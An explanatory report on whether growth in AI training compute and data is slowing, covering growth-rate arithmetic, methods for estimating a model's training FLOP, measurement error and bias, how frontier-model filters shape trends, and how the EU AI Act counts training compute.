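# Is the growth of AI training compute and data slowing down, and how could we tell?

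## What is growing, and what would count as slowing down

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. (FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have used several times more training compute each year and trained their models on increasingly large collections of text. Much forecasting and some law now depend on the expectation that this growth will continue at a similar pace.

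Many of the figures in this field come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. "Frontier" here means models that rank among the largest, usually the top five or ten, by training compute when they come out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, still gives the 5x figure, but it also shows that growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from roughly 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x a year since 2024.

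Both can be true for a while, because a developer can give its largest training run a bigger share of the available chips or keep the run going for longer. But at those two rates, the ratio of the largest run's compute to the available computing power doubles every year, which cannot go on indefinitely. Whether growth is slowing therefore depends on which quantity is meant and how "slowing" is defined.

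### Compute, data and parameters

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size usually means how many it has. During training, chips run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted what came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word.

Dataset size is the number of distinct tokens. The notes to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) give the example of a learner who studies 100 photos of birds and has a dataset of 100, even after going through them several times. Repeated passes, which researchers call epochs, add to the training compute but not to the dataset.

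For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the fields of its model database, uses the example of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens in a single pass, so its training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

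The formula also shows that growth in one quantity can slow without slowing growth in the others. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7x a year. If compute grew 5x a year and data 3.7x, and each model trained on its dataset only once, parameters would have to grow by only 1.35x a year to account for the rest of the compute growth. This is a rough illustration, since the two trends cover different sets of models. A developer could also stop enlarging the dataset and put all the extra compute into a bigger model, without changing the compute trend.

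### Reading a growth rate

Researchers plot compute on a logarithmic scale so that they can see changes in its growth rate. On this scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line, and a lower growth factor gives a flatter line. On an ordinary chart, growth of 3x a year looks much the same as growth of 5x, because both curves lie flat along the bottom and then shoot up at the right-hand edge.

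The same rate has three common forms. Take 5x a year:

- As a growth factor, it is the multiple itself, 5. (In percentages this is an increase of 400%, a frequent source of confusion.)
- As a doubling time, it is 12 × log 2 / log 5 = 5.2 months.
- In orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, it is log₁₀ 5 = 0.70 OOM a year. This is the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | OOM per year | Total growth over five years |
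|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 0.30 | 32x |
| 2.5x | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 98x |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 1,024x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125x |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 0.78 | 7,776x |

Epoch AI reports that the trend among the five largest language models has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. That is about 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), which would take 5.7 years at 0.70 OOM a year, so the reported increase is consistent with that rate.

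OOM per year is the best of the three for comparing rates, because it adds up over time. A change from 5x to 4x a year lowers the slope by only 14%, from 0.70 to 0.60, although the multiplier falls by a fifth. The change in the chip series, from 6x to 2.5x, cuts the slope almost in half. Small differences in slope compound, so after five years at 4x a quantity is only a third as large as it would have been at 5x.

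### Four things that go by the name of slowdown

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows 5x a year for two years. The table compares its path after each of four possible events with its path if the trend continued.

| | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 5x throughout | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 | 3,125 | 15,625 |
| Growth factor falls to 3x | 1 | 5 | 25 | 75 | 225 | 675 | 2,025 |
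| Level halves once, then 5x again | 1 | 5 | 25 | 63 | 313 | 1,563 | 7,813 |
| Pause of one year, then 5x again | 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 125 | 625 | 3,125 |
| Curve bends towards a ceiling of 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 24 | 111 | 385 | 758 | 940 |

A fall in the growth factor is deceleration in the strict sense. The line on the logarithmic chart gets flatter and stays flatter, so the gap to the old trend widens every year. Statisticians often describe this with a kinked exponential, which is two straight lines on the logarithmic scale that meet at a date called the breakpoint.

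A one-off drop in level causes only a fixed delay, because growth then continues at the same rate as before. If something doubles every 5.2 months, halving its level puts it 5.2 months behind its old trend, and it stays 5.2 months behind. This pattern would appear if a developer found a way to train equally good models with half the compute and used the saving just once to spend less.

The effect of a pause depends on how it ends. If growth resumes from the point where it stopped, as in the table, a year's standstill has the same lasting effect as a fivefold drop in level. If growth makes up the lost ground, the pause has no lasting effect. Something like this second case happened to performance per dollar spent on AI chips, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. After a surge in 2023 led by Nvidia's H100 chip, it was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's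 newer Blackwell chips. Growth has averaged 49% a year since 2023, but an observer in mid-2024 could easily have concluded that the trend had ended.

The curve that bends towards a ceiling is the most troublesome, because its early part is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. In the last row of the table the yearly growth factors are 4.98, 4.90, 4.56, 3.46, 1.97 and 1.24, so the slowdown is barely visible in the first two years. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proves a more general result for the product of several S-shaped curves with evenly spaced turning points. The product grows exponentially before the first turning point, then its growth factor shrinks as the components level off one by one, and after the last it is flat. The proof concerns AI capabilities rather than compute, but the shape is the same, and a good exponential fit to past data does not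 rule it out.

By year 5, the path with the lower growth factor has reached 675, the one with the pause 625, and the one with the ceiling 758. Data on AI models is too imprecise to tell these values apart. A year later, the three paths are at 2,025, 3,125 and 940, respectively. It is therefore hard to predict where a quantity will go next from only how far it has fallen below its old trend.

The growth factor can also fall while the yearly additions get larger. Suppose a company's stock of chips grows from 10 to 30, 75, 150 and then 270 over four years. The company adds more chips each year (20, 45, 75 and then 120), but its annual growth factor falls from 3x to 2.5x, 2x and then 1.8x.

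OpenAI may soon be a real example of growth slowing while construction increases. Epoch AI reports that the company had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that figure is 12 gigawatts, capacity will have grown 2.5x a year, down from 3x a year between 2023 and 2025. Growing at that rate in both years, OpenAI would still add about 2.9 gigawatts in 2026 and 7.2 in 2027, compared with roughly 1.3 in 2025, so we can learn very little from news of record construction about whether growth has slowed.

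### Slowdowns that are not there

The line can also flatten when nothing about the underlying growth has changed. There are three common reasons.

An apparent slowdown may be noise. Chip sales, for example, come in waves. Epoch AI finds some evidence that the growth of new chip capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the result is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between product generations. Nvidia had recently begun to ship its next chips, called Rubin, but had not yet recognised any sales of them in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A weak quarter before a new product is noise if sales jump once the product ships in volume.

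Measurement error is a different problem because the plotted value itself is wrong. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 67-fold rise, or about 4.5x a year. But the GPT-4 figure rests on second-hand reports. If it were off by a factor of three, the true growth rate between the two models could be as low as 3x or as high as 6.7x a year. The error could be larger still. In the guide to its *Estimation* methods, Epoch AI classes the GPT-4 figure as "Speculative", a label for which the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken at face value, that interval would allow growth of anywhere from 1.3x to 15x a year, so two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

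A change of definition can also look like a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual, has contributors record the size of a language dataset in words. Our World in Data, which republishes the numbers, gives the unit as tokens in one paragraph and as words in another. An English word is about one and a third tokens. If a series grew a steady 3.7x a year and its keepers switched from words to tokens, it would appear to grow 4.9x in the year of the switch and 3.7x the year after. A chart would show a sharp deceleration caused entirely by the change of unit.

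### Why the rate matters

Small differences in these rates become large over a projection of several years. Epoch AI reviewed the record up to May 2024 and recommended 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for predicting future compute, before allowing for bottlenecks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical treatment of international agreements to restrain AI development, assumes a fixed rate at which the world's installed computing capacity doubles every six months. That is a 64-fold increase over three years. If capacity instead doubled every nine months, the current pace of new chip sales, the increase would be 16-fold.

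The link from compute to what AI systems can do is less certain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out one version of it. Their yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve through experiments, which themselves consume compute. Growth in compute therefore drives both factors, and if it halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. (Halving applies to the slope here: half of 5x a year is 2.2x, not 2.5x.)

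Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. In a forecast based on those projections, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 rather than 2029, the date that the 2019–2025 trend implies. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

The weak point is the assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress. If labour by researchers or AI systems can substitute for experiments, a compute slowdown would slow AI progress less, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes runaway AI-driven software progress. They also tested one of its predictions on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off at the top, but they do not consider the result decisive. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio,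 Clare and colleagues (2026) think AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030.

The growth rate matters directly to regulators because some rules set thresholds in FLOP. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ for its AI Diffusion Framework. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the compute devoted to AI would grow 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of two rates, 6.3x from past training runs and 3.4x from a forecast of chip supply and use, and they call the weighting subjective. They estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (90% intervals).

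Slower growth would lower both counts, and a regulator that had hired for the median forecast of 165 models above the EU's line would have too many staff. Kumar and Manning also looked at a threshold that moves with the frontier and captures every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast for this threshold is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The forecast stays nearly constant because their method allots compute to models according to their size relative to the largest, so how fast the largest grows hardly affects the count.

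## How the training compute of a single model is estimated

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders estimate most of the points on a chart of compute growth. They use two main methods, which both go back to a 2018 OpenAI analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*. The first is to count the operations needed to train a model of a given design. The second is to calculate how many operations the chips performed, using the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

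### Counting operations

The first method uses the formula from the previous section, usually written as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on its input. Each calculation takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4.

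Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good test case because Meta disclosed so much about it. It is a dense transformer, meaning that it has the standard design for language models and uses all its parameters on every token. It has 405 billion parameters, and the technical notes *Llama 3.1* put its training data at 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

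This matches the training compute given in Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. That computation grows with the length of the text. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, which differs from the simple result by about 6%. They recommend a more detailed formula if developers start to train mostly on sequences of over 100,000 tokens.

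For a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters, because the model uses only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts, for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, that was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 31 times too high and more than the figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

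### Multiplying chips by time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips often wait for data from memory or each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20–60%.

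Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Its model card reports 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 78 days if all the chips ran throughout, and Meta put utilisation in the main phase at about 40%. NVIDIA lists the peak speed of an H100 as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. The estimate is then:

C = (30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

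That is 16% above the simple count and 8% above the detailed one. The gap may exist because the chip-hours include interruptions, which would mean the average utilisation was below 40%. Assuming the wrong number format would change the estimate far more. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so an analyst who wrongly assumed that format would get 8.8 × 10²⁵.

The two estimates are partly dependent, because developers generally calculate utilisation by multiplying the operations per token by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. If we put that value into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and the result is again an operation count. Comparing the estimates therefore checks the reported training time and number of tokens, but not the factor of 6.

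Meta's older LLaMA 65B shows how much it helps to know the utilisation rate. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens in about 21 days, using 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. An operation count gives 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculated a utilisation of 49.46% from Meta's reported speed. The hardware method gives 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP with that rate, but 3.5 × 10²³ with 30%, the default for language models in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

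Erben and colleagues report that the methods typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. This seems slightly optimistic. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) compared two ways of obtaining the chip-hours of 119 models, one of which relied on Epoch AI's compute figures. For 19 of the models, the results implied a utilisation above 100% or below 10%. Many of these 19 were fine-tuned, meaning that they were made by further training an existing model, and their compute figures included the original training while their reported hours did not.

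In an example in its guidelines for AI developers, the European Commission (2025) estimates that a language model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. Under the 6ND formula, the model would have needed to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the highest number in *UberWeb*'s table. The chips probably ran far below 50% utilisation or spent some of those hours on other work.

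Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because it then doesn't have to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it lets developers keep their model designs and datasets secret. The Commission lets developers use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, a level of accuracy that outsiders can rarely reach.

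### When the developer discloses little

If a paper doesn't name the chip, an analyst can easily fill the gap with the average speed of the chips in other papers from that year. Estimating compute is much harder when a developer says only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek was the only developer of the new reasoning models to share detailed information about its training methods or compute use.

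According to one second-hand report, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, and Erben and colleagues say that leading training runs usually last two to four months. If the report is correct, the run lasted that long, and utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the total would be between 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. A known cluster size is less useful if the developer may have trained on only part of the cluster.

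Analysts can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curves to find the compute that would normally produce the model's scores, and combines these estimates with any information about the developer's hardware.

This assumes that the unknown model learned about as much from each operation as the models used for comparison. If its developer had found a way to get the same scores with a third of the compute, the estimate would be three times the true figure. Epoch AI therefore compared leading models from 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

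The method also becomes imprecise when scores are near the top of a benchmark. If the odds of a correct answer rise in proportion to compute, an increase in the score from 50% to 52% implies 8% more compute, but an increase from 95% to 97% implies 70% more.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives each record in its database one of three confidence grades. Since a June 2024 update, each grade has stood for a 90% interval. The last column below converts these intervals into standard deviations, assuming that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

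| Grade | 90% interval | Typical basis | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x either way | Reported directly, or only utilisation is missing | 0.30 OOM |
| Likely | within 10x | Important details are ambiguous | 0.61 OOM |
| Speculative | within 31x | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time, leaks or benchmark scores | 0.91 OOM |

These intervals often overstate the uncertainty in compute itself. The grade reflects whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain, so a model can get a poor grade because nobody knows its parameter count, even if there is good information about its chips. Llama 3.1 405B would be graded "Confident", which means a factor of 3 either way, although the estimates above differ by only 16%.

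To combine several uncertain inputs, it helps to take logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. If the errors are independent, their variances also add up:

(total error)² = (error in chips)² + (error in time)² + (error in speed)² + (error in utilisation)²

Suppose an analyst knows the peak speed exactly, the number of chips to within a factor of 1.3, the training time to within 1.5 and the utilisation to within 1.3. In orders of magnitude (OOM), the errors are 0.11, 0.18 and 0.11, which combine to 0.24, or a factor of 1.7. The combined error would reach 2.5, the product of the three factors, only if all three errors were at their maximum and in the same direction.

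### Random error and the growth rate

The growth rate is the slope of a straight line through the logarithms of many estimates. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and this doesn't depend on the date, the errors cancel out on average and the slope is unbiased. They still make it less certain. For a standard least-squares fit:

standard error of the slope = √(s² + e²) / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

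Here s is the real scatter of models around the trend, e is the estimation error, tᵢ is the release date of each model and t̄ is the average date. Suppose there are 25 models, evenly spaced over five years, with a true growth rate of 5x a year and a real scatter of 0.3 OOM. The 90% interval for the growth rate would then be roughly:

| Quality of all 25 estimates | 90% interval for growth per year |
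|---|---|
| No error | 4.3x to 5.9x |
| Confident | 4.0x to 6.3x |
| Likely | 3.5x to 7.1x |
| Speculative | 3.0x to 8.3x |

So we would learn something about the trend even from 25 "Speculative" estimates. Four times as many models over the same five years would halve the standard error. A published interval usually doesn't need to be widened to allow for random errors, because researchers calculate it from scatter that already includes them.

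An error that affects every estimate equally doesn't change the slope either. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculated training costs in two ways. Costs based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average as those based on hardware purchase prices, but grew at a similar rate (2.6x a year compared with 2.4x). Individual estimates were accurate only to within a factor of three or four for most chips.

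Epoch AI made a similar check on compute, using frontier models since 2018. Recorded training compute grew 4.2x a year. For the models with data on chip count, chip speed and training time, the product of the three grew 4.3x a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because some of the recorded compute values come from the same hardware data.

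### Error that drifts with time

It is a more serious problem if the average error changes from year to year. If it changes by d OOM a year, the fitted slope is off by exactly that amount:

measured slope = true slope + d

measured growth factor = true growth factor × 10ᵈ

If analysts estimate every model's training compute from its hardware and always assume the same utilisation, they will underestimate growth when utilisation is rising. Epoch AI found that reported utilisation rose by about 1.1x a year, although it had only 22 models and a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. At that rate, analysts would measure true growth of 5x a year as 5 / 1.1 = 4.5x. More data won't correct this error, because the interval will narrow around the wrong value.

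A drift that begins partway through the series changes its slope. Suppose that developers disclose everything until a certain date, after which the share of secretive ones rises by 20 percentage points a year for four years. If estimates for their models are too low by a factor of two on average, or 0.30 OOM, then d = 0.20 × (−0.30) = −0.06 OOM per year. True growth of 5x a year would appear to slow to 4.4x, even though only disclosure had changed. Once the share stopped rising, measured growth would return to 5x, but the estimates would remain too low on average.

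The bias can also hide a real slowdown. If the estimates for secretive developers were double the true values, perhaps because analysts mistook better training methods for more compute, a real fall in growth from 5x to 4.4x would not show up.

Changes in hardware practice can have an even larger effect. If all developers moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training over three years and analysts didn't notice, the analysts' hardware-based estimates would gradually fall to half the true values. During those years, growth of 5x a year would look like 4x.

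Analysts can check for drift in the estimation error by fitting the trend again without the doubtful estimates. Epoch AI's database records the method behind each compute figure, so analysts can leave out those based on benchmark scores. But this also removes models from the most secretive developers, so a different growth rate could reflect either drifting error or the different set of models.

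## Which models and which computation are counted

The measured growth rate depends on which models an analyst includes and how much of the computation behind them counts as training, even if every compute estimate is exact. Epoch AI's different definitions of a frontier model give growth rates from 3.7x to 5.3x a year for the same years and the same database. An analyst who changed definitions partway through a series could create an apparent slowdown, or hide a real one, even if the data were correct.

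### Choosing the models

Analysts mostly use one of these filters:

- **All notable models.** Epoch AI calls a model notable if it is highly cited, state of the art, widely used, historically important or expensive to train.
- **The running top N.** This is the usual frontier filter, which keeps the N largest models at the time of release.
- **The running maximum.** Only models that set a new record qualify, so this is the top N with N = 1.
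- **Models well above their period's average.** In 2022 Epoch AI took the logarithm of every model's compute and kept those at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for a two-year window. If sizes follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, that is the top 22%.

When Epoch AI reviewed the record up to May 2024, it fitted a single exponential to several sets of models:

| Models included | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
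|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) |
| Well above their period's average | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x (3.4x to 4.0x) |
| Running top 5 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.8x) |
| Running top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) |
| Running top 20 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.4x (5.0x to 5.9x) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4x to 12.2x) |

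Over 14 years, the difference between growth of 3.7x and 5.3x a year compounds to a factor of about 150. Epoch AI prefers the top 10 because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers and small models. The gap probably also comes from the growth of the field. As developers release more models each year, the top 10 becomes a smaller, more extreme share of them, while the older filter still takes roughly the top fifth.

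The choice of N has little effect on the long-run slope, which stays between 5.15x and 5.44x for every N from 5 to 20. This is useful because Epoch AI has changed its own definition of the frontier. In January 2025 its website defined the frontier as the top five models, and that September as the top ten. In November 2026 its database guide gave the top five again.

Outliers distort the running maximum more. If one model is 25 times above a trend that grows 5x a year, no model on the trend can set a record for the next two years. Lohn (2023) used a similar filter, which kept models within 10% of the previous record. Epoch AI considers that filter more sensitive to outliers than its own.

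Restricting the series to one kind of model can also produce a slowdown. Language models started well below the largest systems of other kinds and grew faster until they caught up around 2020. The ten largest then grew about 5x a year, and the drop reflects the end of catching up. A chart of the best-performing models would show slower growth. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) states in a note that most state-of-the-art models in the 2.5 years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is under 1.6x a year, while the compute used by the most compute-intensive models was growing 5x a year.

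The criteria for a "notable" model have also become stricter. When Kumar and Manning used the database in 2025, a model could qualify with 1,000 citations. By June 2026, *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's guide to its selection rules, required 5,000, although Epoch AI's *AI models* page still listed the old number in July. The cost threshold has changed too, from $1 million to the greater of $1 million and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million, which would raise the threshold to $5 million. Both changes remove smaller models, and the citation rule especially affects recent ones, which have had less time to collect citations. The remaining recent models are therefore larger on average, and growth looks faster than it would under the old rules.

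### When few new models qualify

Filters based on size have a particular weakness when growth pauses. Suppose developers release five models a year, and growth of 5x a year stops. New models then fall in the same range of sizes as those from the last year of growth, and all earlier models are smaller. The first new model is one of six in that range, so it has a 1 in 6 chance of being the largest yet. For the tenth, the chance is 1 in 15. The table gives the expected number of models, out of five a year, that each filter would admit.

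| Filter | First year of pause | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Running top 5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Running top 10 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| All models | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The longer a pause in growth lasts, the fewer models from that period qualify to be counted, so the fitted line depends mostly on models from before the pause. The few that qualify are also the larger ones, which makes a flat period look like slow growth.

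In the extreme case, records grow 5x a year for five years and then nobody sets a new one for two years. A line fitted to the record-setting models still gives 5x a year. Plotting the standing record at regular dates, whether or not it is new, shows the slowdown. A line fitted to the year-end values from year 0 to year 7 gives 3.5x a year, and the plot is flat for the last two years.

The older Epoch AI filter doesn't have this problem, because about the same share of models is above average in any period. But its threshold moves when contributors add more small models to the database.

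### What counts as training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Any training after that is called post-training. It now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

This distinction used to matter little, because pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. The paper also reports that compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, had been growing tenfold every three to five months. Suppose total training compute grows 5x a year, while reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 10% in the first year and to 50% in the second. Pretraining compute then grows 4.5x in the first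 year and 2.8x in the second, so an analyst who counted only pretraining would see a sharp slowdown.

There is some evidence that the share has risen that far for at least one product. According to a second-hand account in *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied, the software company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model took more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. But published figures for reasoning training vary widely. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives about 10²³ FLOP for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 10²⁰ for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. It adds that developers don't always make clear which parts of the process their figures include.

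The 6ND formula also leaves out some of the computation in these methods. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses a fuller version:

C = 6NₛD + 2NₜD + 2NₛD_gen

Here Nₛ is the number of parameters in the model being trained, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and D_gen is the number it generates for its own training. In distillation, the model learns to imitate the predictions of a second model, the teacher, which has Nₜ parameters. The last two terms have a factor of 2 because they involve only forward passes.

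If a model trains on all the text it generates and has no teacher, D_gen equals D and the total is 8ND, a third more than the simple formula gives. If it instead trains on a fixed text with a teacher ten times its size, the total is 26ND, more than four times what the simple formula gives. This second total excludes the computation used to train the teacher.

Estimates based on hardware can also overstate the compute used in reinforcement learning, because chips spend much of that stage generating text, which uses them less efficiently. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% utilisation for pretraining but 5–20% for reinforcement learning. An analyst who applied 25% to chips that ran at 12.5% would get twice the true compute.

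Synthetic data, meaning training text written by other AI models, raises a similar problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case and leaves such compute out of its totals. If all developers went from none to that level within a year, actual growth of 5x would appear as 4x in those totals.

This problem didn't start with language models. Most of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, went into simulating games to produce data. Epoch AI counts that compute but excludes AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master from its preferred trend fit for frontier models because they distort the trend.

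### One rule, worked through

The European Commission had to draw these boundaries for the AI Act, whose threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to cumulative training compute. Its general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The main cases are:

| Developers should count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
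| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training any existing models whose parameters they reuse or merge | Training the teacher in distillation |
| Other computation that directly changes the model's parameters | Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results they discard |

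If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. But the computation for a failed experiment doesn't count if the experiment only teaches the researchers something. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The guidelines exclude the training of reward models but don't separately mention the computation needed to run them, so whether to count it is open to interpretation. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a family of language models, uses the Commission's hardware method and includes this computation. It counts the 32 Nvidia B200 chips that ran judge models throughout each stage of reinforcement learning as a separate block of hardware.

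The choice of what to count can greatly change measured growth. The next table shows an invented company's compute over two years, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. Each row includes everything in the row above and adds something more.

| What the total includes | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 10 | 20 | 2.0x |
| + reinforcement learning (close to Epoch AI's definition) | 11 | 40 | 3.6x |
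| + private synthetic data (close to the Commission's) | 12 | 48 | 4.0x |
| + experiments and failed runs | 36 | 180 | 5.0x |

Whether OpenAI's compute rose or fell depends on which computation is counted. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. But it also estimates, from press reports of the company's projections, that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. That total includes both final training runs and experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

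Growth in the compute used for final training runs can therefore slow down while growth in total development compute speeds up. Tracking the total as well would be useful, but outsiders can rarely calculate it. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides an example of the disclosure needed. It breaks down the 48,000 H100-hours used for its original experiments, including about 1,000 for failed runs, calibration and pilots, and separately lists another 3,500 for synthetic data. The proportions in an academic study reveal little about those at a large company, but frontier developers could report their compute in the same categories.

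### Reused models and smaller number formats

Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 10²⁶ FLOP and a year later releases an improved version, made by training that model with another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the total includes the base model, as in Epoch AI's database, the new version has 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and compute has grown 1.2x. If only new computation counts, compute has fallen by 80%. If only new pretraining runs count, the improved version is left out.

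Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Counting this way helps keep multiple versions of one model from distorting frontier trends. If ten products share one large base model and each gets its own entry, they can fill the entire top 10 with nearly identical values, and the trend line will flatten just because the developer released more versions.

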